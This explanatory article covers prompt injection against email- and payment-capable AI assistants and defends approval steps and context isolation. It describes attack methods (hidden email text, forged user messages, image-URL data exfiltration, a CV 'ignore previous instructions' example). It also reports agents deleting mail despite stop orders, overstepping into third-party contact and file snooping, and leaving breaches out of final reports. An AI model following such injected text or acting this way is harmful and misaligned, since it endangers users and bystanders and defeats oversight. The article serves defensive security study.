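# Human approval and context isolation for language-model tools that affect several people

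## Assistants that read other people's messages and act on other people

A language-model assistant is a program built around a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The first assistants only answered questions. Newer ones also send email, edit shared documents, book appointments and spend money, so their actions affect people who never opened the program. They also read what other people have written, and that text can change what they do. Two mitigations for these risks are human approval, which requires the user to agree to an action before it runs, and context isolation, which uses software to keep other people's text away from the model that chooses the actions.

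Assistants with these powers became mass consumer products in 2026. In September Meta released Muse, which connects to a person's email, calendar, payment and shopping apps. Ortutay (2026), in *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy*, explained that a chatbot helps to draft an email, while an agent can in theory receive a coworker's message, work out what the user might want to reply and send the reply on its own. Google followed in November with a Task mode for Gemini, free for hundreds of millions of people in six countries. It draws on the user's emails, calendar, passwords, files and payment cards, according to Newsroom America's *Google's Gemini Can Now Book Appointments, Pay Bills and Order Groceries* (2026). In one of Google's examples, it phoned two car dealerships at once and booked a service appointment. It disclosed straight away that it was an AI,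 and businesses can opt out of such calls, but the people who answered had not chosen to use Gemini. Paul (2026), in *Meta launches AI agent that can access other apps to send emails*, noted that Muse's access to real data raises the stakes for users and also for "others who may be on the receiving end of agent misbehavior". Meta employees who tested Muse had reported that it sometimes uploaded sensitive information without permission.

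### Prompts and tool calls

A prompt is all the text a model receives before it produces its next output. In an assistant, the user's question may be a small part of it. The rest can include the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the conversation so far, descriptions of the available tools, and any emails, web pages or documents the software has fetched. The model processes all of this as a sequence of tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and computes which token is likely to come next. The software adds that token to the sequence, and the model repeats the calculation.

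A language model only produces output, so it cannot send an email itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". It can produce a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Ordinary software then carries out the request. OpenAI's *Function calling* divides the process into five steps. The application sends the model a prompt and a list of tools, the model returns a tool call, and the application runs the matching code. The application then sends the result back to the model with everything that went before, and the model writes either a final answer or another tool call, which the application handles in the same way. The tool descriptions go into the system prompt, so they are in the same context as the user's request and the results of earlier actions.

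Suppose Ana has an assistant that can read her mail, send mail and pay bills. Ben, a supplier, emails her an invoice for €480, and Ana asks the assistant to pay it. The model's first tool call searches her mailbox for messages from Ben. The software runs the search and puts Ben's email into the next prompt. The model's second tool call is a payment, with Ben's account number and the amount filled in, and its third is an email telling Ben that the money is on its way. The payment and the email are consequential actions because, unlike the search, they change something outside the conversation. Ana didn't type the account number or the amount, so the model had to take both from Ben's message to be useful to her.

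An outsider can also email Ana. If the assistant opens that message, perhaps because she asked for a summary of the morning's mail, the outsider's words enter the prompt the same way Ben's do.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

Developers use tags to mark where each part of a prompt came from. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, describe the prompt as one continuous stream of tokens, which these tags divide into roles such as system, user and tool output. Developers intend the system prompt to take priority over the user, and tool output to inform the model without instructing it. But the tags are part of the same stream, and a model follows them only as far as it has been trained to.

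Ye and colleagues wrapped identical passages in different tags and trained simple classifiers to recover the tag from a model's internal activity, so the classifiers could learn only the effect of the tags. They then took text written in the style of a model's private reasoning and tagged it as the user's. In the open model gpt-oss-20b, the style outweighed the tag, and the classifier gave an average probability of 85% that the text was the model's own reasoning.

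Older software can prevent this kind of mix-up. In an attack known as SQL injection, attackers have for decades typed database commands into web forms, and careless sites have run them. Sites can prevent this by sending the command and the data to the database separately, so that the database never runs the data as a command. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that language models offer no equivalent, because inside the model there are no instructions and no data, "only the 'next token'". He thinks it very possible that nobody will ever fully fix this.

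There is a mathematical version of this argument. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, start from the fact that a model turns every token into a list of numbers by one shared rule, whoever wrote the token. Suppose an ideal observer sees only those numbers and has to guess whether they came from a trusted or an untrusted source, with even odds beforehand. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

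½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far apart the two sources' numbers lie. It is 0 if they have the same distribution and 1 if they never overlap. At TV = 0 the guess is a coin toss; at 0.9 the observer still errs 5% of the time; only at 1 does the error vanish. For single tokens the overlap is plain, since words like "you" and "should" occur in instructions and in emails alike. A model also computes later states that take the surrounding text into account, and for these Pant and colleagues assume an overlap. They do not prove it. That makes the theorem less sweeping than it first appears, though the classifier results of Ye and colleagues are some evidence that the assumption holds in practice. The theorem also leaves out systems in which something outside the model decides which tool calls may run.

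The single stream is a design choice, and researchers are trying others. *Multi-Stream LLMs* (2026) reports training two fairly small models to take in the different kinds of text as parallel streams. On nearly every test, attacks succeeded less often against them than against the same models trained in the ordinary way. For ordinary models, separators, role labels and written warnings are useful practice, but none of them is a hard security boundary, roughly as *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes.

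### Prompt injection and the confused deputy

Outside text is anything in the prompt that neither the user nor the tool's developer wrote. Prompt injection occurs when outside text makes the model do something that the text's author wants and the user did not ask for. Security writers often call this "indirect" prompt injection, to distinguish it from users trying to talk a model out of its own rules. In David C's example, a recruiter has a model score job applications. One candidate hides an instruction in a CV to ignore previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. If the model complies, the candidate has directed a system they have no access to.

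If an assistant can act, a message can order it to take an action. In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) imagined an email that tells an assistant to delete all of its owner's emails and arrives just before the owner asks for a summary of new mail. Ana's outsider could write a message asking the assistant to forward her bank statements, or to pay an invoice that she never received. The outsider can't get into her mailbox or her bank account, but the assistant can. The next section covers how often such attempts work against current assistants.

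In computer security, a program in this position is called a confused deputy, after Hardy's *The Confused Deputy*, a 1988 account of an accident at the timesharing company Tymshare. Many customers there used the same compiler, a program that turns source code into something a machine can run. The compiler had permission to write files in its own directory so that it could keep usage statistics there. It also let each customer name a file to receive debugging output. One customer gave the name of the company's billing file, which was also in that directory. The operating system checked whether the compiler was allowed to write there, found that it was, and let it overwrite the billing records.

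According to Hardy, the problem was that the compiler "serves two masters and carries some authority from each", and had no way to state whose authority it was using at a given moment. He did not blame its code, which had been correct when it was written. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using authority that they themselves lack. Ana's assistant has her authority over her mail and money, and a stranger's words can influence how it uses that authority.

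The comparison does not extend to the remedy. Hardy's remedy was to give the compiler a separate permission for each file, so that it could write debugging output only where the customer was entitled to put it. That worked because the compiler received the file name as a distinct item from a known source, whereas a stranger's request reaches the assistant as one sentence among others. For this reason David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies and advises designers to focus on limiting what a confused one can do.

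### Designed for one person

The people involved with Ana's assistant have different roles, and one person can have several. Ana is the user. Ben is an author of outside text because he wrote the invoice. He is also the payee, and he becomes a recipient when the assistant emails him. The outsider is another author of outside text. If Ana's business partner could also give the assistant instructions, the partner would be a co-user and the assistant would be a shared assistant. A bystander gives no instructions and may receive nothing, but still appears in the assistant's work, such as the colleague whose illness Ben mentions in passing or someone who talks near a microphone. An affected party is anyone other than Ana whom an action reaches. If the €480 goes to the wrong account, Ben is an affected party because he goes unpaid.

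Most assistants make no such distinctions. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Single-User-Oriented LLM-based Assistants Involve Others*, use the term single-user assumption for organising an assistant's information and authority around one primary user. This assumption is built into the standard conversation format, which has a single role for human input, and into training, which rewards the model for satisfying whoever fills that role. Ana's assistant has one memory, which may hold things Ben told her in confidence. Its one set of permissions is Ana's and covers every message anyone has ever sent her. It takes instructions only from Ana, and nothing in its design represents what Ben has agreed to or would object to.

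Chen and colleagues reviewed research up to September 2026 to find where this assumption fails. They began with 4,086 database records and ended with 58 studies, 38 of them from 2026. They sort the ways in which other people become involved into direct and indirect. Direct involvement includes several people sharing one assistant, and an assistant writing to, negotiating with or otherwise dealing with others for its user. It also includes people who believe they are using separate assistants but whose data is mixed without their knowledge. In one case, two users ran the same application in separate sessions, but the server kept their data in a temporary store that did not distinguish between them. Indirect involvement happens through information, such as when an assistant infers something sensitive about a friend from the user's messages and calendar, or through microphones and cameras that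 pick up whoever is nearby.

The review places people who receive an assistant's messages under direct involvement, where they make up 41 of the 100 cases. This group includes people like Ben, who has never operated Ana's assistant and may not know that it exists, so "direct" in these figures does not mean that a person chose to take part.

The 58 studies yielded 118 distinct risks. Some are mistakes about who is speaking or whose preferences are whose. Others are leaks of one person's information to another, or group plans that leave out somebody's constraints. Others concern authority, where assistants obeyed the lower-ranking of two people or let a message from a coworker or customer redirect the user's tools. Researchers had built or tested a response to 32 of the 118 risks (27.1%) and had only proposed one for 70 (59.3%). Chen and colleagues found no response to the other 16 (13.6%).

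Chen and colleagues caution that these shares describe a body of research and are a poor guide to how often things go wrong for real users. The review included only studies that reported a risk, one study could contribute as many as eight risks, and 30 of the 58 studies were preprints. For the 27.1%, the response did not necessarily solve the problem. The review also found that none of the studies demonstrated a control that reliably stops an invalid approval or false evidence from leading to a completed action, a gap that bears closely on Ana's invoice.

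### The two mitigations

An approval is a user's yes or no to one action proposed by the model, given before the action runs. The software holds the action and shows it to the user instead of running it at once. Before paying Ben, the assistant would show Ana the payee, the account number and the €480 amount, and it would send the money only if she agreed. Willison described this arrangement in 2023 for assistants that handle email, where the interface asks the user for permission before carrying out the model's instruction to send or delete a message.

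Context isolation keeps outside text out of the prompt of the planner, the model that chooses which tool calls to make, so it takes effect before the planner has proposed anything. In Willison's design, a second, quarantined model reads outside text such as Ben's email but cannot call tools. An ordinary program, the controller, passes material between the two models. To pay the invoice, the planner outputs an instruction for the controller to fetch Ben's latest email and store it under a label, such as VAR1. Its next instruction is for the quarantined model to find the amount and the account number in VAR1, which the controller stores as VAR2 and VAR3. The planner then requests a payment of VAR2 to VAR3, and the controller fills in the real values when it executes the payment. Throughout, the planner's prompt contains Ana's request and the labels, but no text that Ben or a stranger wrote.

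## How an outside message or a plain error becomes an unwanted email or payment

Without human approval or context isolation, the model that reads Ana's mail also controls what her assistant does next, so an outsider who wants her money only has to send an email that the assistant will read.

### From the inbox to the bank

The outsider sends Ana a message that looks like ordinary business mail and includes a request for payment to the outsider's own account. It sits unread in her inbox. Even if she opens it, she may not see the request, because it can be hidden. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) describes text coloured to match its background, and characters that a model processes but an application doesn't display.

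On Monday Ana asks which invoices are still unpaid. The model's tool call searches her mailbox, and the software puts the results into the next prompt, with Ben's invoice next to the outsider's message. The search has worked as its developer intended, and nobody has broken into anything. Brodt and colleagues call this stage initial access, a term they borrow from the study of malware.

The mail can influence any plan the model makes, so a sentence that makes a payment look like the sensible next step can turn a question about invoices into a payment. If the outsider wanted something that models are trained to refuse, the message would also have to overcome that training, which Brodt and colleagues treat as a separate stage called privilege escalation. But Ana's assistant pays invoices all the time, and for actions that a model would perform anyway, getting the text into the prompt may be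 enough.

The resulting payment call has the same format as the one for Ben. The software runs it with Ana's credentials, and the bank receives a valid instruction from her account. Unless the developer has built a way to track sources, the call doesn't record that the account number came from a stranger's email. The software adds the bank's confirmation to the prompt, and the model then answers Ana's question but may not mention the payment.

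The payment doesn't have to happen immediately. In some attacks, the outside text delays the action until the user makes a harmless remark later in the conversation. In others, the text enters the assistant's long-term memory and affects later conversations. Brodt and colleagues reviewed 36 studies and incidents and found that, over three years, attacks on real products had grown from three stages to five. A single doctored web page can also reach every user whose assistant fetches it.

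### Incidents in real products

Criminals have started to try this. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails carrying hidden instructions for AI assistants as well as the usual bait for human readers. The finding doesn't show how often such attempts work. Detailed descriptions of the attack routes come from researchers who attacked real products and reported the flaws.

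In December 2026 Cato AI Labs, the research team of the security company Cato Networks, disclosed three attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot under the name ReLeak. Copilot is the assistant in Word, Outlook and Teams, and it can read a worker's emails, chats and files. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) describes how the attacks work. An email with hidden instructions arrives and stays unread. When the user later asks Copilot for something legitimate, Copilot retrieves the email, and the instructions cause it to leak confidential data to the attacker's server. The data could leave through the address of an image, a link to a saved file, or code. In the image version, according to Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026), Copilot wrote the data into an image's web address, and when the user's browser loaded the image, it passed the data to the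 attacker through Microsoft's Bing.

The victim did not have to open the email, click on anything or approve any permission. An approval step for emails and payments would probably have missed the image version, because few developers would think to require approval for displaying an image. Colleagues and customers whose messages were in the mailbox were also exposed, whether or not they had ever used Copilot. Microsoft fixed the three flaws on September 17, November 11 and November 15, and Cato knows of no real attack that used them.

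Cato's researchers, who had exposed a similar flaw a year earlier, concluded that "too little progress has been made", according to Faisal (2026) in *An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief*. Other researchers had found leaks in Copilot in the meantime. In June, *Attackers tricked Copilot into leaking sensitive data through Bing* (Okemwa, 2026) described one that exposed login codes and company files. In August, TechRadar's *Experts manage to hack Microsoft Copilot* covered another, which used malicious links and tampered with the assistant's memory. Microsoft also patched that one, but fixing flaws one at a time seems to leave more for someone else to find.

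ReLeak exposed data, while a different set of flaws let an attacker send email to strangers in a company's name. In *Your chatbot can email people on your behalf. Who checked that?*, Heaton (2026) describes how Inti De Ceukelaire of the security company Intigriti tested customer-service chatbots that can email customers a transcript of their chat. Some did not properly check who was asking. De Ceukelaire forged the sender's address on a message to pose as a genuine customer, then typed a simple instruction into the chat to make the chatbot write a phishing email and send it to someone else. Because the email came from the company's own support address, a recipient who checked the sender would have found nothing wrong.

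De Ceukelaire earned more than $50,000 in bug bounties, which companies pay for reported flaws, from a few weekends of such tests. He typed his instructions into the chat himself rather than injecting them through somebody else's inbox, but the chatbot was still a confused deputy. The person harmed by such an attack is neither the attacker nor the company that runs the chatbot. Heaton proposes separately checking each action a chatbot can take, including who asked for it.

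### What the standard tests measure

Incidents show that a route exists. To estimate how often it works, researchers use benchmarks, which are fixed collections of test tasks. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) has four simulated settings: office mail and calendar, the chat program Slack, travel booking and online banking. It contains 97 ordinary user tasks and 27 attacker goals, and pairs every task with every goal in the same setting. This gives 144 test cases for banking, which has 16 tasks and 9 goals, and 629 across all four settings.

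One banking task resembles Ana's. The user asks the assistant to pay a bill stored in a file, while one of the attacker's goals is to send as much money as possible to the attacker's account. The attack text appears where an outsider could plausibly put it, such as a file or the body of an email.

After each run, ordinary code checks the simulated accounts to see whether an email went out or money moved. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, since text that hijacks the assistant might hijack the judge too. They report the attack success rate alongside the task completion rate, both with and without an attack, because an assistant that did nothing would have an attack success rate of zero. As *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains, AgentDojo also gives the attacker's goals to the assistant as plain user requests.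 If the assistant can't achieve a goal even then, its failure to do so under attack isn't evidence that it resisted.

In the 2024 study, models completed fewer than 66% of the tasks when there was no attack, and attacks on the best-performing models succeeded in fewer than 25% of cases. These rates are out of date, but it is still useful to know that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, partly because weak models failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to carry it out.

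*WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measured that effect directly, with assistants that operate websites by clicking and typing. It used working copies of the software-development site GitLab and a Reddit-style forum. The attacker could write posts, comments and reports of software problems, as any member of the public can, but could not alter the rest of the page. Several of the 21 attacker goals affect third parties. In one, the assistant sends another forum member a private message promoting a dubious credit scheme, and in another it publicly accuses someone of lying, both under its user's name. *Who Pays the Price?* argues that the harm from an injection depends on who the victim is, which a single success rate can't show.

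WASP measures how often an assistant starts on an attacker's task and how often it finishes. Across the models tested, assistants started in 16 to 86% of cases and finished in 0 to 17%. With OpenAI's o1, the figures were 85.7% and 16.7%. Many attacks failed because the assistant wasn't capable enough to complete them, and assistants have become far more capable since.

Later papers describe other ways in which WASP can make an assistant look safer than it is. In a typical task, the assistant comments on a problem report to say that the team is working on it. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) points out that an assistant can do this without reading the description that holds the attack, and replaces the task with one where the right comment depends on the description. *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) adds that an assistant may appear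 to resist an instruction only because following it is too much work. *ceLLMate* (2025) reports that WASP's fixed attacks stopped testing defences much as models improved.

### Attackers who adapt

A low attack success rate on a benchmark means that an assistant withstood a particular list of attacks, often ones that its developers could have studied. A real attacker can change an attack after seeing it fail. Even if the attacker only repeats an attack that works 1% of the time, the chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from each failure should do better.

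Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences this way. Their attacks repeatedly tried candidate texts on the defended system, scored the results, and used the best to write the next batch. In some versions a language model proposed the changes, and in one that model was also trained on the scores. They also held a contest in which more than 500 people attacked by hand. The original papers had reported attack success rates near zero for most of the defences, but against these attacks the rate rose above 90% for most of the 12.

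The results on AgentDojo are the clearest, because the fixed and adaptive attacks have the same goals. One defence marks text with special separators and tells the model how to treat it. Another repeats the user's request after the outside text. The benchmark's own attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these defences, but the adaptive search succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Against a model trained to resist injections, the attack success rate rose from 2% to 96%.

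Separate detectors, which scan text for signs of an attack, did little better. Three of the four missed more than 90% of attacks, and the fourth missed 71%. Many of the successful texts contained nothing obviously hostile. They presented the attacker's action as a routine step that company policy required before the user's task could go ahead. A detector strict enough to catch such texts would also block much legitimate office email.

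These percentages measure an attacker's success after refining the text over repeated tries, so they do not mean that 95 of every 100 hostile emails work. Nasr and colleagues also gave their attackers ample computing power and, when they were attacking detectors, let them see the detector's confidence as they worked. Ana's outsider can't see that, but can open an account with the same assistant and practise on their own inbox.

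Two of the 12 defences mainly target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get around a model's rules. None of the 12 isolates the planner from outside text, so the study is evidence against defences that leave the decision to a model reading the attacker's words, but it provides little evidence about other designs. Newer benchmarks have begun to include adaptive attacks. For example, *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (2026) tests web assistants with pop-ups that look like ordinary notices, such as a security check, and conceal what a click will do.

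### Whether agents will always be vulnerable

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) argues that better training may never close the gap for fully autonomous assistants. Pant and colleagues' argument depended on whether a model can tell whose text it is processing, but Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian think a problem would remain even if instructions were perfectly separated from data. For example, an email might ask for a travel refund and state that the department head has approved it. An assistant that correctly treats this statement as data, not as an instruction, still has to determine whether it is true.

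Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian build on contextual integrity, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy. It holds that a flow of information is appropriate if it fits the norms of its setting, which depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the kind of information and the conditions for sharing it. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian extend the theory to actions. On this account, an attacker needs only one false claim that would make the action appropriate if it were true, such as a claim that someone approved it.

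Suppose an email arrives from Ben's real mailbox, saying that his firm has changed banks and giving a new account number. In one possible world Ben wrote it. In another, a thief who has broken into Ben's mailbox wrote the same words. If the assistant has no other evidence, it must treat the two cases alike. Let *p* be the probability that it pays the new account. Then

P(it pays, if a thief wrote the email) + P(it withholds payment, if Ben did) = *p* + (1 − *p*) = 1

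so at least one of the two error rates is ½ or more. Cleverness doesn't help, because the assistant has nothing to be clever about.

The proof is sound, but it establishes less than the paper's title suggests. It applies only where two such indistinguishable cases exist, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say that it does not show that they exist in every deployment. A phone call to Ben on a number that Ana already had would tell the cases apart. The theorem also doesn't determine which of the two errors to accept. An assistant that never changes a payee's account because of an email has *p* = 0 and never falls for this trick, but it sometimes pays Ben late. That tradeoff seems worthwhile for payments. But an assistant that has to handle hundreds of routine requests a day could lose most of its usefulness by refusing everything uncertain. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian plausibly predict that such ambiguity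 will become more common as assistants gain autonomy.

Their experiments show that current practice is far from even this limit. They set up Anthropic's claude-sonnet-4-6 as an email assistant and gave it a request that authorised only reading, such as summarising the inbox. Prewritten emails that falsely claimed authority got it to send something in 0.67% of cases. Then a model acting as the attacker, which could see the assistant's standing instructions, wrote an email and revised it using feedback on how it had failed. It had three separate attempts of up to 15 rounds each. At least one attempt succeeded in 96.7% of the 150 scenarios, and the attacker's first email worked in 61.4% of cases.

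The most common successful tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user. In one example, the assistant had flagged the original email as a prompt injection but mistook the forged permission in the revised version for the user's own words. The best emails also worked on models they were not written for. Of these emails, 92.6% worked on Google's gemini-3-pro, 89.3% on OpenAI's gpt-5.2 and 63.3% on OpenAI's gpt-5.4. This supports the worry about attackers practising in private. Companies have since replaced these models, so the exact rates will have changed, but the gap between fixed and adaptive attacks appears in both this study and that of Nasr and colleagues.

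Detectors were again of little use. The researchers gave two versions of Meta's Prompt Guard a set of emails, half of which falsely claimed that the assistant already had permission to act. On a scale where 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is perfect, the detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59.

The assistant's instructions told it to send email directly without asking the user first, so the 96.7% was measured with approval deliberately switched off. Asking Ana would have supplied the missing evidence, because she knows whether she wrote the forged message. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian list consulting the user among the ways to resolve the ambiguity, but this works only when the user knows something the assistant doesn't. When the email says that Ben has a new bank account, Ana sees the same words as her assistant, so her approval adds no evidence unless she checks with Ben.

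### Harm with no attacker

An assistant can also do damage with no outsider involved. If Ana has two suppliers called Ben, it may pay the wrong one. If she asks it to "sort out" an invoice because she wants to dispute a charge, it may pay the bill instead. It may also tell Ben, without being asked, that she is short of money this month.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian measured several mistakes of this kind. In one test, the user wanted only a summary of an email, which mentioned that an automated reply would be fine. The open model Llama-3.3-70B sent a reply 49.8% of the time. A version with extra training against prompt injection did so 85.1% of the time, so resisting attackers and following the user's wishes are evidently different skills. Standing instructions encouraged both models to send without asking when they judged it appropriate, which will have raised the figures.

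Another test used 100 email threads in which a colleague made two requests at once. The user had authorised the first kind, such as updating an internal tracker, but not the second, an email to somebody outside the organisation that might confirm a deal with a supplier or disclose salary details to a recruiter. When the user said nothing about outside contacts, gpt-5.2 sent the external email in 65% of the threads, gpt-5.4 in 34% and claude-sonnet-4-6 in 6%. When the user added that external messages needed their sign-off, gpt-5.4 and claude-sonnet-4-6 never sent it, but gpt-5.2 still did in 12% of threads, so a rule in the prompt doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it.

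Models were also less likely to overstep after handling legitimate requests. In 300 further scenarios, a user gave the assistant an area of work, and someone then asked it for something outside that area. When this was the first request they received, the three models tested complied 30 to 36% of the time. When they had already handled some legitimate requests, the rate fell to 7.0% for claude-sonnet-4-6 and to about 24% for gemini-3-pro and gpt-5.4. An assistant may therefore be most likely to overstep when it is new and its user has little experience with it.

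Ordinary technical errors can also lead agents to act unsafely. Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Meltdowns*, gave computer-using agents simple jobs, such as opening a file or fetching a web page, and simulated common errors: a missing file, a denied permission, a page that no longer exists, a site that refuses repeated requests. The tests contained no hostile text. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs with an error (64.9%), the agent did or planned something that the researchers rated as a medium or serious breach of security, privacy or safety. They call these episodes accidental meltdowns. Using the same grading, they found one medium breach and no serious ones in 406 successful runs without an error.

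Much of this was snooping through files or getting round access controls, so 64.9% is not the rate at which agents harm other people. In the runs with OpenAI's GPT-5, however, the researchers counted 192 cases of medium or serious unauthorised contact with third parties, planned or carried out, and 113 of them followed a missing web page. In one run, an agent that couldn't download a dataset looked up the site's owner, found an email address in the owner's CV, and wrote to ask for the file. The mail tool was simulated, so nobody received the message. A resourceful person might have done the same to finish the job, but the user had not asked the agent to write to anyone.

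During an early trial, an agent running GPT-5.2 looked for a text file that did not exist on a researcher's website. When it failed to find the file, it guessed at other addresses, found the researcher's account on the code-sharing site GitHub and read every text file there. One file contained a well-known set of test questions for AI safety, including requests for instructions on making a bioweapon. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account the agent was using, and the matter escalated to university administrators and campus security.

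Users have reported comparable accidents outside the laboratory. Jha and colleagues cite Jason Lemkin's July 2025 account of a Replit coding agent that deleted his entire database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change anything. They also cite a February 2026 report in which Meta's director of AI alignment described how the agent OpenClaw had deleted her email. *Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) describes milder cases that developers had seen earlier. During the development of Magentic-One, an experimental system, its agents tried to recruit human help and drafted freedom-of-information requests to complete their tasks.

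Context isolation offers little protection here, because outside text is not the problem in most of these cases. A planner that has only Ana's request in its prompt can still pick the wrong Ben or misread what "sort out" means. Isolation can even hide a mistake. If the quarantined model reads €480 as €4,800, the planner receives only the label VAR2, so it can't detect the odd amount. The threads with two requests are an exception, because a colleague's email prompted the unwanted message and keeping that email from the planner might have prevented it. Jha and colleagues note that designers built isolation and similar defences to counter attackers. They call the value of these defences against meltdowns unclear and did not test it.

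Approval is more likely to work because it applies to an action regardless of its cause. If the software shows Ana the payee's full name, the account and the amount, she can see that it has picked the wrong Ben, and she is a more reliable source than any model on whether she wanted the invoice paid. An approval step on outgoing mail would have stopped the message to the dataset's owner if the user had read it and rejected it. It would not have stopped the agent from reading through a stranger's files unless the developer had also required approval for searches. Ana can't safely skip approval and rely on the assistant's account of its work afterwards, because agents' final reports omitted 41% of the medium and serious breaches they had successfully carried out.

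## How an approval step works

In April 2023 Willison called human approval the best defence then available for an assistant that might receive a hostile email. He also doubted that it would work well, because people would tire of the requests and click "OK" to everything (see the next section). In his design, the software around the model asks the user for approval, so the model doesn't control whether the request is made.

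### From proposal to payment

An approval step is one more check in the program that carries out the model's tool calls.

Suppose the model processes Ben's email and generates a request to pay €480 to the account number in it. The program checks whether payments need approval. They do, so it stores the request with every value filled in, shows it to Ana with buttons to approve or reject it, and stops until she chooses. If she approves, the program sends the stored request to the bank and puts the bank's reply in the model's next prompt. If she rejects it, the program sends nothing to the bank and tells the model that she refused. The model can then propose something else, but any new request needs its own approval.

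OpenAI offers developers a ready-made version of this mechanism. In its example, a developer adds one setting to a tool that cancels customers' orders. The model can still try to cancel an order, but the run pauses until a person agrees. According to OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, the pause applies to the whole run, so it also covers requests from a second agent that the first has given some of the work. OpenAI's sample code saves the paused run to a file, loads it later, shows a person the tool's name and inputs, and resumes from the same point, so Ana could answer hours later.

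The approver's answer has to reach the program by a route that outside text can't use, such as a button. A "yes" typed into the conversation is less secure if the model interprets it, because outside text can contain a forged "yes".

### Why the pause has to be in code

Ana could tell the assistant to ask her before it sends anything. Models usually comply, but in Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's tests gpt-5.2 sometimes sent external emails anyway.

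An agent can also lose the instruction to ask for approval. Fortune (2026) reported that Summer Yue, the Meta alignment director whose email OpenClaw deleted in February 2026, had told the agent to confirm before acting. In a post quoted by Willison, she said she had asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and to do nothing until she told it to. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that the software replaced older parts of the conversation with a summary to make room, a process called compaction, and her instruction was lost. She then told the agent to stop several times, but it kept deleting.

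Anthropic warns of the same failure in the documentation for Claude Code, its programming agent. If a user writes "don't push", an automated reviewer treats that as a reason to block the agent from publishing code. But the reviewer rereads the conversation each time, so it can lose the instruction if compaction removes it. Anthropic tells users who want a guarantee to add a deny rule, which the software stores separately and applies in every mode.

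Leaving a dangerous tool off the model's list does not reliably stop the model from calling it. *The unauthorized tool call problem* (Czapla, 2026) describes how Claude 4.5 called a function that Czapla had not given it. The function ran because it existed in his programming environment and nothing checked the name. He later switched off his own library's check and got Claude Opus 4.6 to call a forbidden function for reading secrets. The same model refused when he added an exclamation mark to his message. A developer who saw only the refusal could wrongly conclude that the model calls only the tools on its list. The dependable fix is a line of code that compares the requested name with the permitted ones.

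An approval rule enforced in code applies only to actions that pass through it. A rule on the email tool, for example, won't stop an agent that can also run commands on the computer from sending the message that way.

### Approving one exact action

Ana's approval applies only to the payment she saw. If the recipient, amount or content changes afterwards, the software should ask her again. Otherwise an attacker could get a harmless action approved and then alter it before it runs.

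The simplest safeguard is to run the stored request rather than have the model write it again, since the second version might differ. If the request has to pass through other software first, the program can compute a hash of it when Ana approves and again just before it runs. A hash is a short string that changes if any character of the request changes. If the two hashes don't match, the approval is void. Similarly, Claude Code can deny a call if other software altered the call's input after an automated review.

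A fingerprint of the request may still miss changes in the things it refers to. If Ana approves an email with the attachment "prices.pdf" and somebody replaces the file before the email goes out, the request is identical but the recipient gets a different document. The fingerprint should cover the file's contents too. A mailing list causes the same problem if its membership changes.

A tool can also change after a user approves it. *Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) discusses attacks on tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting tools to models. In one demonstration, researchers at Invariant Labs built a tool that offered a fact of the day. After the user accepted it, the tool replaced its description with instructions that made the model send the user's WhatsApp history to the attacker. Some programs showed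 the description at the start but gave no warning when it changed, so an approval should lapse when the tool changes.

Approvals should also expire and work only once. If Ana answers the next morning, her business partner may already have paid Ben. If the connection fails after she approves, the program may get no confirmation that the bank received the payment, and trying again could pay Ben twice.

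### What the user needs to see

A poor request would be a box with the words "Pay invoice?" and two buttons. It doesn't tell Ana which Ben she is about to pay, how much, or into which account. If an outsider's email had prompted the payment, the box would look exactly the same. A better one would ask "Pay €480.00 to Ben Moreau?" and give the details:

| Item | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
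| Payee | Ben Moreau | Ana's request, matched to her list of suppliers |
| Account | NL00 EXMP 0000 0077 31 | Ben's email of 2 June |
| Amount | €480.00 | Ben's email of 2 June |
| Earlier payments | None to this account | Ana's bank records |

Now Ana can catch the wrong Ben or a misplaced decimal point. She can also see that the account number came from an email and that she has never paid into that account. If she has paid Ben through a different account before, the request should show that too, because the change could mean that a thief with access to his mailbox sent the new number. To learn whether the new account is his, she still has to ask him or use a check that involves the payee.

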